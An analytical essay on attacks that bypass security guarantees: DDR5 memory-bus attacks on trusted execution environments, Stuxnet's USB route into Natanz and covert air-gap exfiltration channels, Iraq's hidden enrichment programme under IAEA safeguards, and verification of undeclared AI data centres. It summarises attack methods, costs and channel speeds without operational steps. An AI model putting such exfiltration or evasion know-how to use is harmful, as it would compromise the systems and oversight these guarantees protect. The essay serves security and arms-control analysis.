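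Stealing a key does more damage when many machines share it. Secret, a cryptocurrency network, gave all its validating computers the same master key. The team could obtain it by attacking a single node, without having to break the attestation system.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. One of them, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also read deterministic ciphertexts passively and extracted an SGX attestation key. TEE.fail extended this attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

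Battering RAM, from the University of Birmingham and KU Leuven, used an interposer costing less than €50 to redirect requests for one memory address to another. This let the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory, and the attack also worked on AMD's SEV. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry it out without leaving a trace.

### The chipmakers' replies

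AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the researchers had succeeded, but said it did not plan any mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". It had given the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, responding to a report that either led up to Battering RAM or described it.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise said that the research did not change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. In a longer note on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) traced that statement to a paper it had published in 2021. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the public catalogue number for a security flaw, and said that relying parties "should understand the physical protection properties" of the machines they trust.

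These replies accurately describe what the companies had excluded. AMD's bulletins cite a technical paper from January 2020, and AMD's Singh wrote in slides that SEV-SNP does not protect against attacks on data buses while the system is running. In the earlier notation, bus attacks lie outside the threat model T, so TEE.fail was an end run around SEV-SNP's guarantee. Without hardware on the bus, a hypervisor was no better able to read a protected virtual machine than before.

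Other documents promised more, or seemed to:

- Kaplan and colleagues wrote that AMD's memory encryption gives "strong protection" against "DRAM interface snooping", meaning eavesdropping on the connection to the memory. They also said that even a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre would be unable to read a customer's virtual machine.
- Intel's white paper on TDX describes added defence against "limited forms" of physical attack, among them active attacks on the memory interface.
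- The Linux kernel's documentation, in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, drops the word "limited" and says that TDX protects virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks".
- Nertney and Mandakolathur list among Nvidia's goals that interposers on the memory bus should not be able to leak data. Three pages later they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

Judged by Nvidia's goal, TEE.fail appears to fall within the threat model. It is debatable whether an attack that a hobbyist can carry out for under $1,000 counts as "sophisticated." AMD's phrase "strong protection" is too vague to determine whether the attack falls within its threat model, but a customer who read only AMD's paper could fairly feel misled.

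### Should the customers have known?

The chipmakers have good reasons for excluding bus attacks. TEEs protect against hostile software on the server, which can attack from a distance and reach many machines at once. Large cloud providers also guard their buildings. The Ritual engineer described armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and thought an interposer attack there would involve too many people to be easily kept secret. A provider caught spying on its customers would probably lose more than it gained.

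Some people in the industry never thought TEEs should remove the need to trust the host. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, said that treating the host as untrusted was a bad threat model. In a comment that the Ritual engineer quoted, Glaze said the technology was meant to make it technically too expensive to force a provider to hand over customer data.

Many customers bought confidential computing for the purpose Glaze rejected. Schneier accepted that an attacker needs physical access to the machine, but replied that enclaves are meant to stop that kind of attacker. Chuang and colleagues found that server TEEs are designed on the assumption that the operator will keep the hardware safe, but many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator. In a cryptocurrency network open to anyone, the operator may be anonymous and able to profit from cheating.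 The team tested BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, and showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

I would not treat these customers alike.

Memory-bus attacks do little harm to a hospital that uses a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers, but they take away the main protection of a network that admits strangers. An AI company that rents GPUs from a small host is somewhere in between, and a standard attestation doesn't show how well that host guards its servers.

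### A known route that still surprised people

The memory bus was already a known route of attack. The chipmakers had excluded such attacks from their security guarantees, and in 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone watching the bus could learn which memory addresses an enclave used. The Ritual engineer had been warning since June 2024 that attestation does not prove where a machine is.

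Cost seems to have been one reason the warnings had little effect. Chuang and colleagues noted that projects using TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as something for laboratories with expensive equipment. That was reasonable given the $170,000 figure, but it meant the projects were relying on high equipment prices to protect them from attacks that the TEEs' published guarantees excluded, and the equipment later became cheaper.

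Someone using a chatbot on a confidential GPU is also several steps removed from the exclusion. They depend on the company running the chatbot, which may depend on a software kit, which depends on Nvidia's GPU and Intel's processor. Intel stated the condition about physical access in its technical papers, while the user saw a successful check. Even specialists struggle to understand parts of this chain. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) called Nvidia's confidential mode critical for sensitive AI work in the cloud, but found that it had proprietary components and undocumented functions.

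### What changed in 2026

Chuang and colleagues expect bus attacks to stay practical for the foreseeable future, and Intel told them that no update to the processor's built-in code could repair the encryption engine. Some recent Intel chips have an integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel lists the same generations among those that TEE.fail affects. Researchers are working on chips that would resist physical tampering without a guarded building, though the Ritual engineer thought these were years away.

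In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed how to extract a root secret from AMD's older Milan processors using software alone. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand hostile software on the server, so this attack appears to fall within its threat model, and AMD can't answer it by saying that physical attacks are out of scope.

Most of the progress has been in proving where a machine is or who owns it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, proposed combining the processor's attestation with one from a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified. Their protocol ties both attestations to the same physical machine, so an operator can't pair a genuine cloud certificate with a server at home. They proved that this works even if the host's software is malicious. The proof still assumes that the data centre's owner won't tamper with the hardware, on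 the grounds that a scandal would cost the owner more than the attack could earn.

Intel's engineers are developing a simpler signed statement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, specifies how an owner, such as a cloud provider, can vouch that a particular machine belongs to it. A customer could then reject an otherwise valid attestation from a machine with an unknown owner. The statement identifies the owner but doesn't show whether anyone is guarding the machine.

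The Ritual engineer found that Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a protected virtual machine is running in its cloud, but Google had no equivalent for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it on their own server and get an attestation that looked as if it came from Google. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Amazon's Nitro system does attest that it is running in Amazon's cloud, but it doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access.

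Every affected network that published a response either added controls on who could join or already had them. Secret, for example, now admits machines on Azure automatically but requires approval for others. A reader of the engineer's post asked whether the advice meant trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that their custody of the machines closed the gap for now, but conceded that a government with power over a provider remained a threat.

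The chipmakers have changed their wording less. AMD's bulletin on TEE.fail lists no revision since 28 October 2025, and the Ritual engineer knew of no announced SEV-SNP equivalent of Intel's ownership statements. Intel still treats bus attacks as out of scope, but its draft would let customers check who has custody of the hardware.

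## Air-gapped networks and removable drives

Guards can keep a stranger away from a server's memory bus, but they are less useful against something an employee or contractor brings in unknowingly. Most known attacks on air-gapped networks have depended on someone doing this.

An *air gap* is a physical separation between one network and all others. Armies, power companies and stock exchanges use air gaps for systems that are too important to expose. The gap guarantees that no network path leads in or out, so an attacker on the internet can't send anything to the system or receive anything from it.

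The owner wants to prevent a wider loss, such as stolen secrets or wrecked machinery. The gap does that only if nothing else carries data or code across it, and something nearly always does, because software needs updates and engineers bring in new settings and take away logs. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) noted that engineers often program industrial controllers, the small computers that run valves and motors, from Windows machines that are not connected to the internet or even to the site's internal network. Somebody has to carry files to those machines.

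### How Stuxnet reached Natanz

Iran enriches uranium at Natanz in gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin at more than 1,000 revolutions per second. In the late 2000s it ran them in groups of 164 called cascades, with Siemens controllers managing speed and pressure. The control systems had no internet connection, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

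Stuxnet was malware written to sabotage those controllers. A Belarusian antivirus company reported it in June 2010. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* noted that most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it.

The earliest known version of Stuxnet hid in project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, when somebody plugged a removable drive into an infected computer, Stuxnet infected any Step 7 project files on the drive. An engineer who then opened one of those projects on another computer would infect that computer too.

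The version that attackers released in 2009 could spread between computers without Step 7. From March 2010 it also exploited a flaw in Windows shortcut files to run automatically from an infected drive. Every copy kept a list of the computers it had passed through, which let Symantec trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations. All five had a presence in Iran and, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed*, were in the industrial control business. At one of them, somebody had put the same infected USB key into three computers.

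Symantec's Liam O'Murchu concluded from the infection lists that every Stuxnet infection had started outside the Natanz plant (Virus Bulletin, 2014), contrary to the once widespread belief that the worm had escaped from Natanz and then spread around the world. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, argued that the attackers had infected contractors, who had legitimate access and much weaker security than the plant. Sooner or later they would carry their laptops and USB sticks inside and connect them to the most critical systems. The contractors also worked for other clients, which is how Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers by September 2010.

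Symantec thought Stuxnet probably spread first over local networks and then used removable drives for the "last and final hop" to the computer that programs the controllers. Symantec called this scenario speculation, based on what the code could do.

The gap did make the attack harder, because the attackers could not expect to send commands to a computer with no outside connection. They had to build everything needed for the sabotage into the malware, and they had no way to call the attack off once it had infected a controller.

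### Was the gap ever breached?

Nobody has shown that there was a network path into the control systems Stuxnet sabotaged. Stuxnet was an end run because the sabotage (L in the earlier notation) happened without an attacker reaching the controllers over a network from outside (H).

A contractor's laptop is part of the plant's network while it is plugged into a controller, and it may be on the internet that evening. But as long as it is never on both at once, no message can pass directly from the internet to the controller. If the contractor left a mobile connection running during the visit, the plant would be relying on an air gap that no longer existed.

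### What happened to the centrifuges

The early version of Stuxnet closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. Meanwhile it replayed 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings in a loop, so the operators' screens showed a normal process.

The later version of Stuxnet attacked the speed of the rotors. In a fifteen-minute attack, it commanded them to speed up from a normal 1,064 revolutions per second towards 1,410. About 27 days later it slowed them towards 2 and brought them back up. Rotors vibrate as they pass through certain speeds and can break each time. The top speed was close to the limit of the aluminium, but Albright and colleagues calculated that the rotors may not have reached it. With one type of motor supply that Stuxnet targeted, a rotor gained about 0.35 revolutions per second every second, so in fifteen minutes it would go from 1,064 to about 1,381.

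The usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from the quarterly reports of international inspectors. At the end of January 2010, 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant were disconnected. Albright and colleagues inferred that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Up to ten percent of these centrifuges normally broke each year, but 1,000 was a lot to lose in such a short time.

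The inspectors' figures don't show what broke the centrifuges. A badly made batch could also be the cause, although Albright and colleagues wondered why such a batch would have lasted so long. They couldn't confirm that the plant used the motor power supplies Stuxnet searched for. But the normal speed written into Stuxnet's code matched the speed an official had given them for Iran's centrifuges in 2008, before the attack was public.

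Other accounts of the damage vary widely. Yonah Jeremy Bob's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* puts the number at around 2,000 centrifuges. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to problems with "a limited number", while the head of its atomic agency said that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. At a July 2025 hearing, a US congressional chairman still qualified the figure of 1,000 with "reportedly" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026).

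The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even less certain. Langner estimated that the attack set it back two years, but wrote that the outcome was unclear. Production of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were apparently breaking, though it stayed far below what they were designed to produce. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, enough to replace every one it was running, so Langner thought the attackers wanted to wear the machines out and make Iran's engineers doubt themselves.

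### Who carried it in

Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic. According to SC Media's summary of their report, *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either used a USB drive himself or infected a plant engineer's computer.

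In 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant named a different man, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai. One of its sources said the malware came in on a water pump he installed. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump* quoted Langner's objection that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time of the operation, would not confirm the pump story because the matter is still classified.

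A mole and the unwitting contractors could both have played a part, since the Dutch accounts concern the early operation, around 2007, and the five organisations were infected in 2009 and 2010. Langner suggested that the attackers added self-replication because they could no longer infect authorised staff's computers directly. In either case, the malware came in with people or equipment that the plant had admitted.

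### Seventeen frameworks and one kind of hardware

Stuxnet is the most famous attack on an air-gapped system, but the Slovak security company ESET (2021) counted 17 malware frameworks built to attack such systems over about 15 years. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together, and ESET included one only if it had a covert, offline way to communicate between the isolated system and the attacker. Researchers exposed four of the 17 in the first half of 2020.

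All 17 frameworks used USB drives to move data across the air gap. ESET found no case, proven or suspected, in which a framework had used sound, light, heat or radio instead. More than three-quarters of the frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows's autorun feature, which starts a program when someone inserts a drive. All of them attacked Windows and were used for spying, including Stuxnet, which collected information about engineering projects as well as sabotaging controllers.

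Most of the frameworks begin on an ordinary office computer with an internet connection. When somebody plugs in a USB drive, the malware copies itself onto it. When that person uses the drive on the isolated network, the malware runs, gathers files and hides them on the same drive. It sends them to the attacker when the drive is next plugged into a connected computer. About half of the frameworks could only send data out. The others could also bring in commands, though usually just a few simple ones.

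In rarer cases the attackers used no connected computer, and everything suggested that they had someone on site to insert the drive and collect it afterwards. ESET's total also includes three frameworks that are known only from leaked documents and reportedly operated between 2013 and 2016.

One of the 17, Agent.btz, infected a laptop attached to US Central Command's network and spread to classified systems. The Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it, according to slides from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev.

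The later cases fit the pattern less neatly. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, announced in 2023 that it had found more malware for stealing data from air-gapped systems. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) lists tampered hardware and compromised suppliers alongside portable media as ways across a gap, and gives the 2024 attack on Hezbollah through weaponised pagers and radios as an example. Pagers are not an air-gapped computer network, but an organisation that isolates its computers still has to buy them from a supplier. Saboteurs had supplied Iran's nuclear programme with doctored mechanical and electrical equipment before Stuxnet.

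### Sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have found dozens of ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a removable drive. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel is the most prolific of these researchers. His methods make an infected computer send data by varying something that a receiver outside it can detect, such as fan noise or the flicker of an indicator light.

These are *covert channels*. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) distinguishes them from side channels, which work even if nobody has compromised the device. In a covert channel, malware on the device deliberately encodes and transmits the data. Guri states this assumption in the slides: "We assume that an attacker already has a foothold". The attacker still needs some other way to get the malware onto the device, because the channel only provides a way to send data out.

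*xLED* (2017), a paper on router lights, collected the speeds of earlier channels. The table below uses five of its figures, with the highest speed where the paper gives a range. The last two columns show how long each channel would take to send a 256-bit encryption key and a one-megabyte file without errors or interruptions.

| Channel | Bits | Time for a key | Time for one megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
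| Radio waves from a USB connection | 4,800 per second | 0.05 seconds | 28 minutes |
| One indicator light on a router | 1,000 per second | 0.3 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Hard disk noise | 3 per second | 85 seconds | 31 days |
| Fan noise | 0.25 per second | 17 minutes | 1 year |
| Heat | 8 per hour | 32 hours | 114 years |

Distance also limits these channels. The heat channel works between two computers side by side. In Guri's *COVID-bit* (2022), an ordinary smartphone picks up emissions from a computer's power supply, and the advice in the paper's subtitle is to keep at least two metres away. In *RAMBO* (2024), radio waves from a computer's memory carry hundreds of bits per second to a nearby receiver.

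In October 2026, *SPECTER* added a channel that signals by controlling the power to a USB device. The channel is so slow that the paper concentrates on short, valuable secrets. *Talking to the Airgap* works in the opposite direction, sending radio commands to embedded devices that have no radio. That would give an attacker some of the control that Stuxnet's makers lacked, but it too assumes that the attacker's code is already running on the device.

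### Why attackers have preferred the drive

The known attacks suggest that owners of air-gapped networks should worry about maintenance traffic before covert physical channels, partly because an attacker who needs a USB drive to get in can usually use the same drive to get the data out. A drive holds far more than any of these channels could send in a reasonable time. The victim's own staff carry the drive, so the attacker can stay in another country, whereas most covert channels need a receiver in or near the room.

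A site could take that advantage away by letting drives in but never out. Malware could then enter but would have no easy way to send data back, so attackers might find a slow radio or light signal worth using. Their preference for USB drives therefore partly reflects how the victims ran their networks, and it could change if sites adopted stricter rules.

The claim also depends on which attacks people have found. Security companies discover malware largely through reports from computers that run their products, and air-gapped computers don't send any. ESET called this a significant blind spot. SecurityWeek noted that one of the frameworks, USBStealer, existed by 2005 but had no public description until 2014. Somebody uploaded the first known Stuxnet sample to a public malware-checking service in 2007, and the antivirus industry took six years to recognise it. *Researchers find malware that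 may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, June 2026) reported on another newly uncovered cyberweapon, which corrupted mathematical calculations.

The blind spot probably makes USB malware overrepresented in the count. Most of the frameworks leave a component on a connected computer, where an antivirus product may detect it. An attack that used a tampered machine and a radio receiver in the next building might leave nothing on any connected computer. ESET also counted only malware, so its total excludes eavesdropping on the natural emissions of an uninfected machine.

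In 2013 the researcher Dragos Ruiu claimed to have found a real covert-channel attack, in which malware called badBIOS used ultrasound to link infected computers through their speakers and microphones. Two German researchers then showed that such a link was feasible. But Ruiu never shared evidence that antivirus companies could have used to identify the malware, according to SideChannel's *USB-based malware raises suspicions of hostile attacks in air-gapped environments*.

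ESET advises defenders to block the techniques that known malware uses before those not seen in any public case. That seems right for most sites, because shielding a room against radio leaks achieves little while contractors plug in unchecked laptops. The advice is weaker for an organisation that already controls its drives strictly and is guarding a few encryption keys against a foreign government. Fan noise would take a year to leak a megabyte, but it could leak a key in 17 minutes.

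## Nuclear inspections and Iraq's undeclared programme

A government under nuclear inspection may itself be the attacker, unlike the owner of an air-gapped network, who is trying to keep attackers out. A government that wants a bomb also controls the sites and much of what the inspectors see.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most countries without nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they agree not to acquire any and to accept these checks, known as *safeguards*. Iraq joined in 1969. After it lost the Gulf War in early 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret enrichment programme for about a decade, partly at a site they had been visiting twice a year.

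### What inspectors checked before 1991

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard agreement between a country and the agency. The country declares its nuclear material, describes the facilities that hold it and reports every change. Inspectors check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 30, so its books should show 90. If the inspectors measure 89.8, the missing 0.2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for", and they must decide whether measurement error could explain the difference. Seals and cameras reduce this work, since the contents of a container with an intact seal should not have changed.

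The agreement's stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from civilian use to weapons, other nuclear explosives or unknown purposes. The risk of early detection is also meant to deter countries from trying. A "significant quantity" is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to Bunn's *International Safeguards*. Inspectors are there to detect diversion and have no power to stop a country from taking its own uranium.

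INFCIRC/153 also limits the inspectors. On routine visits they may go only to "strategic points" agreed with the country, and they normally give between a day and a week's notice. Routine inspections of a reactor are limited to an average of 50 inspector-days a year. If the IAEA finds a country's information inadequate, it can seek a *special inspection* elsewhere, but it must first consult the country and get its agreement. In a dispute, the agency's board can call on the country to act.

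### The other buildings at Tuwaitha

Iraq's main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. Inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there. These areas took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

In June 1981 Israel bombed a third reactor at Tuwaitha before it started operating. Iraq then turned to secret uranium enrichment, which raises the uranium's share of uranium-235. It worked on electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion, gas centrifuges, chemical enrichment and laser separation. The diffusion project occupied three large buildings at Tuwaitha from 1982 to mid-1987, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq also built several generations of electromagnetic equipment on the site while the IAEA continued to inspect the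 reactors.

Two former inspectors, Davis and Kay, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the whole programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth $5–10 billion. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* (Dillon and Baute, 2001) put the cost at more than $3 billion. Iraq was building a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, a near copy at Ash Sharqat and a weapons centre at Al Atheer. It had made virtually no highly enriched uranium when the war began. Albright thought in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) that the electromagnetic plants would have been very unlikely to produce enough for a bomb before 1992, and would probably have taken longer.

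### How the programme came to light

The first clue to Tarmiya's importance came by accident. During the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building there, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment.

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything relevant to nuclear weapons and told the IAEA to carry out inspections. Iraq replied that it had no material usable in weapons. The first inspectors arrived in mid-May and quickly found most of the declared fuel. At Tarmiya they noticed an enormous electricity supply, which didn't fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers. During their visit an Iraqi engineer defected and described a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. The discs turned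 out to be magnets for the enrichment project.

Inspectors traced the equipment to a military camp in June, but Iraq kept them out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June they arrived at another camp without notice. Guards refused to let them search it but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors made what Davis and Kay called "a 30-km end run around the facility" and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men fired on them.

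Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July but still denied that it was for weapons. In September inspectors found weapon design reports and procurement records in Baghdad. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days to get the documents back, and in October Iraq admitted to weapons research.

### Why nobody had looked

Enrichment experts had largely dismissed the electromagnetic method because the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War. Davis and Kay recalled that even after inspectors began to uncover the project, some experts still found it hard to believe that Iraq was relying on it.

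Dillon and Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team in turn, thought press reports from the late 1980s should also have aroused suspicion. A British minister told Parliament in April 1991 that Britain had repeatedly voiced concerns about a covert programme (Hansard (1991)). But Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member asking for a special inspection in Iraq or offering data to justify one. The IAEA had never carried out a special inspection anywhere, and its policy was not to work with intelligence agencies.

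### Did Iraq break the guarantee?

The IAEA's annual report for 1990 stated that the agency had detected no diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material. The agency wrote that it was reasonable to conclude that material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use or "was otherwise adequately accounted for". That conclusion held up well. In May 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had buried some reactor fuel in farmland to protect it from the bombing, but Iraqi staff readily showed them the pits, and none of the fuel appeared to have gone into weapons.

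In the earlier notation, H is a diversion of a significant quantity of safeguarded material that inspectors fail to detect in time. The loss, L, is a weapons programme that grows without a warning from inspectors. Iraq brought about L without H, so its enrichment programme was an end run around the guarantee that the IAEA checked and reported on each year.

The wording of INFCIRC/153 supports a stronger guarantee. It covers "all" nuclear material in "all" peaceful activities in a country, declared or not. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, defines diversion as using, for a prohibited purpose, any material that a country has committed to peaceful use. Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, and by that definition it diverted whatever part of it went into the weapons programme. On this reading, the IAEA was supposed to detect the diversion and didn't,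 which would make the programme an in-model attack.

The broader reading seems closer to what the treaty's members wanted, but inspectors had no practical way to act on it. They had spent twenty years gathering evidence about declared material at declared places, and understandably drew conclusions only about that. Dillon and Baute accepted that Iraq was a serious failure of safeguards, but said it was "made inevitable by a fundamental weakness of the system itself".

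Iraq also planned to defeat the narrower guarantee by diverting safeguarded fuel. In mid-August 1990, shortly after invading Kuwait, its leaders ordered scientists to take the highly enriched fuel from the research reactors and make a bomb within six months. Inspectors visited that November, and the IAEA announced that all safeguarded material in Iraq could be accounted for (Hansard (1990)). The announcement was apparently accurate, although the order to divert the fuel was three months old. The project was behind schedule when bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors learned of it only in 1995, after the minister in charge of the weapons programme defected.

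This would have been an in-model attack, since the accounts and seals were meant to catch such a diversion. They might not have caught it in time, because with two inspections a year, Iraq might have had almost six months between visits, about as long as it thought it needed.

Iraq did commit one small violation at a site the inspectors were watching. It secretly made about three grams of plutonium from undeclared fuel in an inspected reactor, and another three grams from fuel that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. The total was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so the main guarantee still held.

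### The Additional Protocol

More accurate measurements of the declared uranium would not have revealed the enrichment buildings. The IAEA needed to find out about places that countries had not declared, and the existing agreements allowed it to do some of this work. It began using satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, water or plants and a laboratory looks for traces of nuclear work. Sampling can reveal the use of a machine that a country removed before a visit, because removing every particle the machine left behind is harder than removing the machine.

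Wider declarations and access needed new legal authority. The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, and each country decides whether to add it to its safeguards agreement. The protocol changed the inspectors' work in several ways:

- A country must describe its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment.
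- Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already there for another inspection, two hours can be enough, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains.
- They can collect environmental samples at other locations, including places the country has not declared as nuclear.

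Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the buildings next to the reactors that afternoon. Iraq might have refused, but the refusal would have been a warning.

According to the IAEA, the protocol's principal aim is to provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". This extends the guarantee that inspectors try to support. A hidden enrichment plant in a country that has accepted the protocol is therefore much harder to classify as an end run, because if inspectors conclude that no such plant exists, their conclusion is false.

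### Acquisition path analysis

Inspectors can't search a whole country, so they need to decide where to look. The IAEA uses *acquisition path analysis*, which works backwards from the material needed for a weapon through the plausible ways a particular country could get it. The method resembles the attack trees that security engineers draw. *Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, distinguishes paths that divert declared material, misuse a declared facility or use undeclared facilities. IAEA staff then set detection targets for the steps on each path and choose inspections to meet them. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues described a software tool, Pathfinder, that helps staff do this consistently.

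An imaginary country has one research reactor and a store of fuel. Under the old rules, inspectors have a 90 percent chance of noticing missing fuel and a 50 percent chance of noticing that somebody has put undeclared material in the reactor. They never look for hidden plants. The new rules let them move some effort from the store to the rest of the country. All the figures in the table are invented.

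| Path | Chance of detection, old rules | Chance at each step, new rules | Chance of detection, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert declared fuel | 90% | Removing the fuel 80%, hidden processing 20% | 84% |
| Misuse the reactor | 50% | Using undeclared material 50%, hidden processing 20% | 60% |
| Use hidden plants throughout | 0% | Obtaining uranium 20%, converting it 10%, enriching it 30% | 50% |

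A path stays secret only if inspectors miss every step. For the hidden plants, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, so the chance of detection is also about 50 percent. Inspectors have become slightly worse at protecting the declared fuel, but the risk of detection on a government's safest path has risen from zero to about 50 percent. Under the old rules, even perfect monitoring of the fuel store would not have raised that risk, because the government could still have used the hidden plants.

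The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. A government good at hiding one plant will probably be good at hiding the next, so the true figure could be lower. The chances of finding hidden plants are also the hardest to estimate, because there is no list of undiscovered plants to check the estimates against. Analysts rely heavily on expert judgement for these estimates and for deciding which paths are plausible. In 1990 most experts would probably have ranked electromagnetic separation among the least plausible. Thorne concluded that people working against proliferation should "not discount any possibility", but an agency with limited staff has to discount some.

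### Cost, intrusion and refusal

In 2023 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Searching for undeclared sites adds to this workload, and most searches in honest countries will find nothing. Path analysis is partly meant to limit the work by letting the IAEA reduce checks on the less worrying paths.

Governments and companies also have legitimate secrets. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors must avoid "undue interference" and ask for only the minimum information they need. The protocol covers more research, manufacturing and buildings with no nuclear material, where there are more secrets to protect. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors could make unannounced visits to places they had never seen, interview scientists at work and test rivers for signs of nuclear activity. Dillon and Baute considered these rights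 far beyond anything a country would grant voluntarily. Iraq had accepted them after losing a war, and it still obstructed the inspectors.

The most serious objection to the Additional Protocol is that the countries with the most to hide can refuse it. Of the 181 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2023, 45 had no Additional Protocol in force. Many of the 45 may have little nuclear material, but the protocol exists because inspectors can't take that for granted. Countries that declare only small quantities of material qualify for lighter checks, which leaves a related gap. In 2024, 15 of them still used an early version of this arrangement, and the IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions about them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

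A country can also stop cooperating after it has accepted inspections. On 2 July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran enacted a law suspending all cooperation with the IAEA. By early September inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to The Mining Journal (2025). In a study for the Harvard Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment, a former head of IAEA safeguards argued that even the protocol sometimes gives inspectors too little authority.

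These objections aren't reasons to return to the old system. Other governments can at least see a refusal and respond to it, whereas before 1991 Iraq could cooperate with every routine inspection and still keep its programme secret.

### Undeclared data centres

Any international limit on training AI models would face the same problem. Inspectors could monitor every declared data centre perfectly while a government trained a forbidden model somewhere else. Signed attestations from the chips wouldn't help, because the government would have no reason to send any from a hidden data centre.

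In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the search for undeclared chips a central part of their proposal. The institute believes that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

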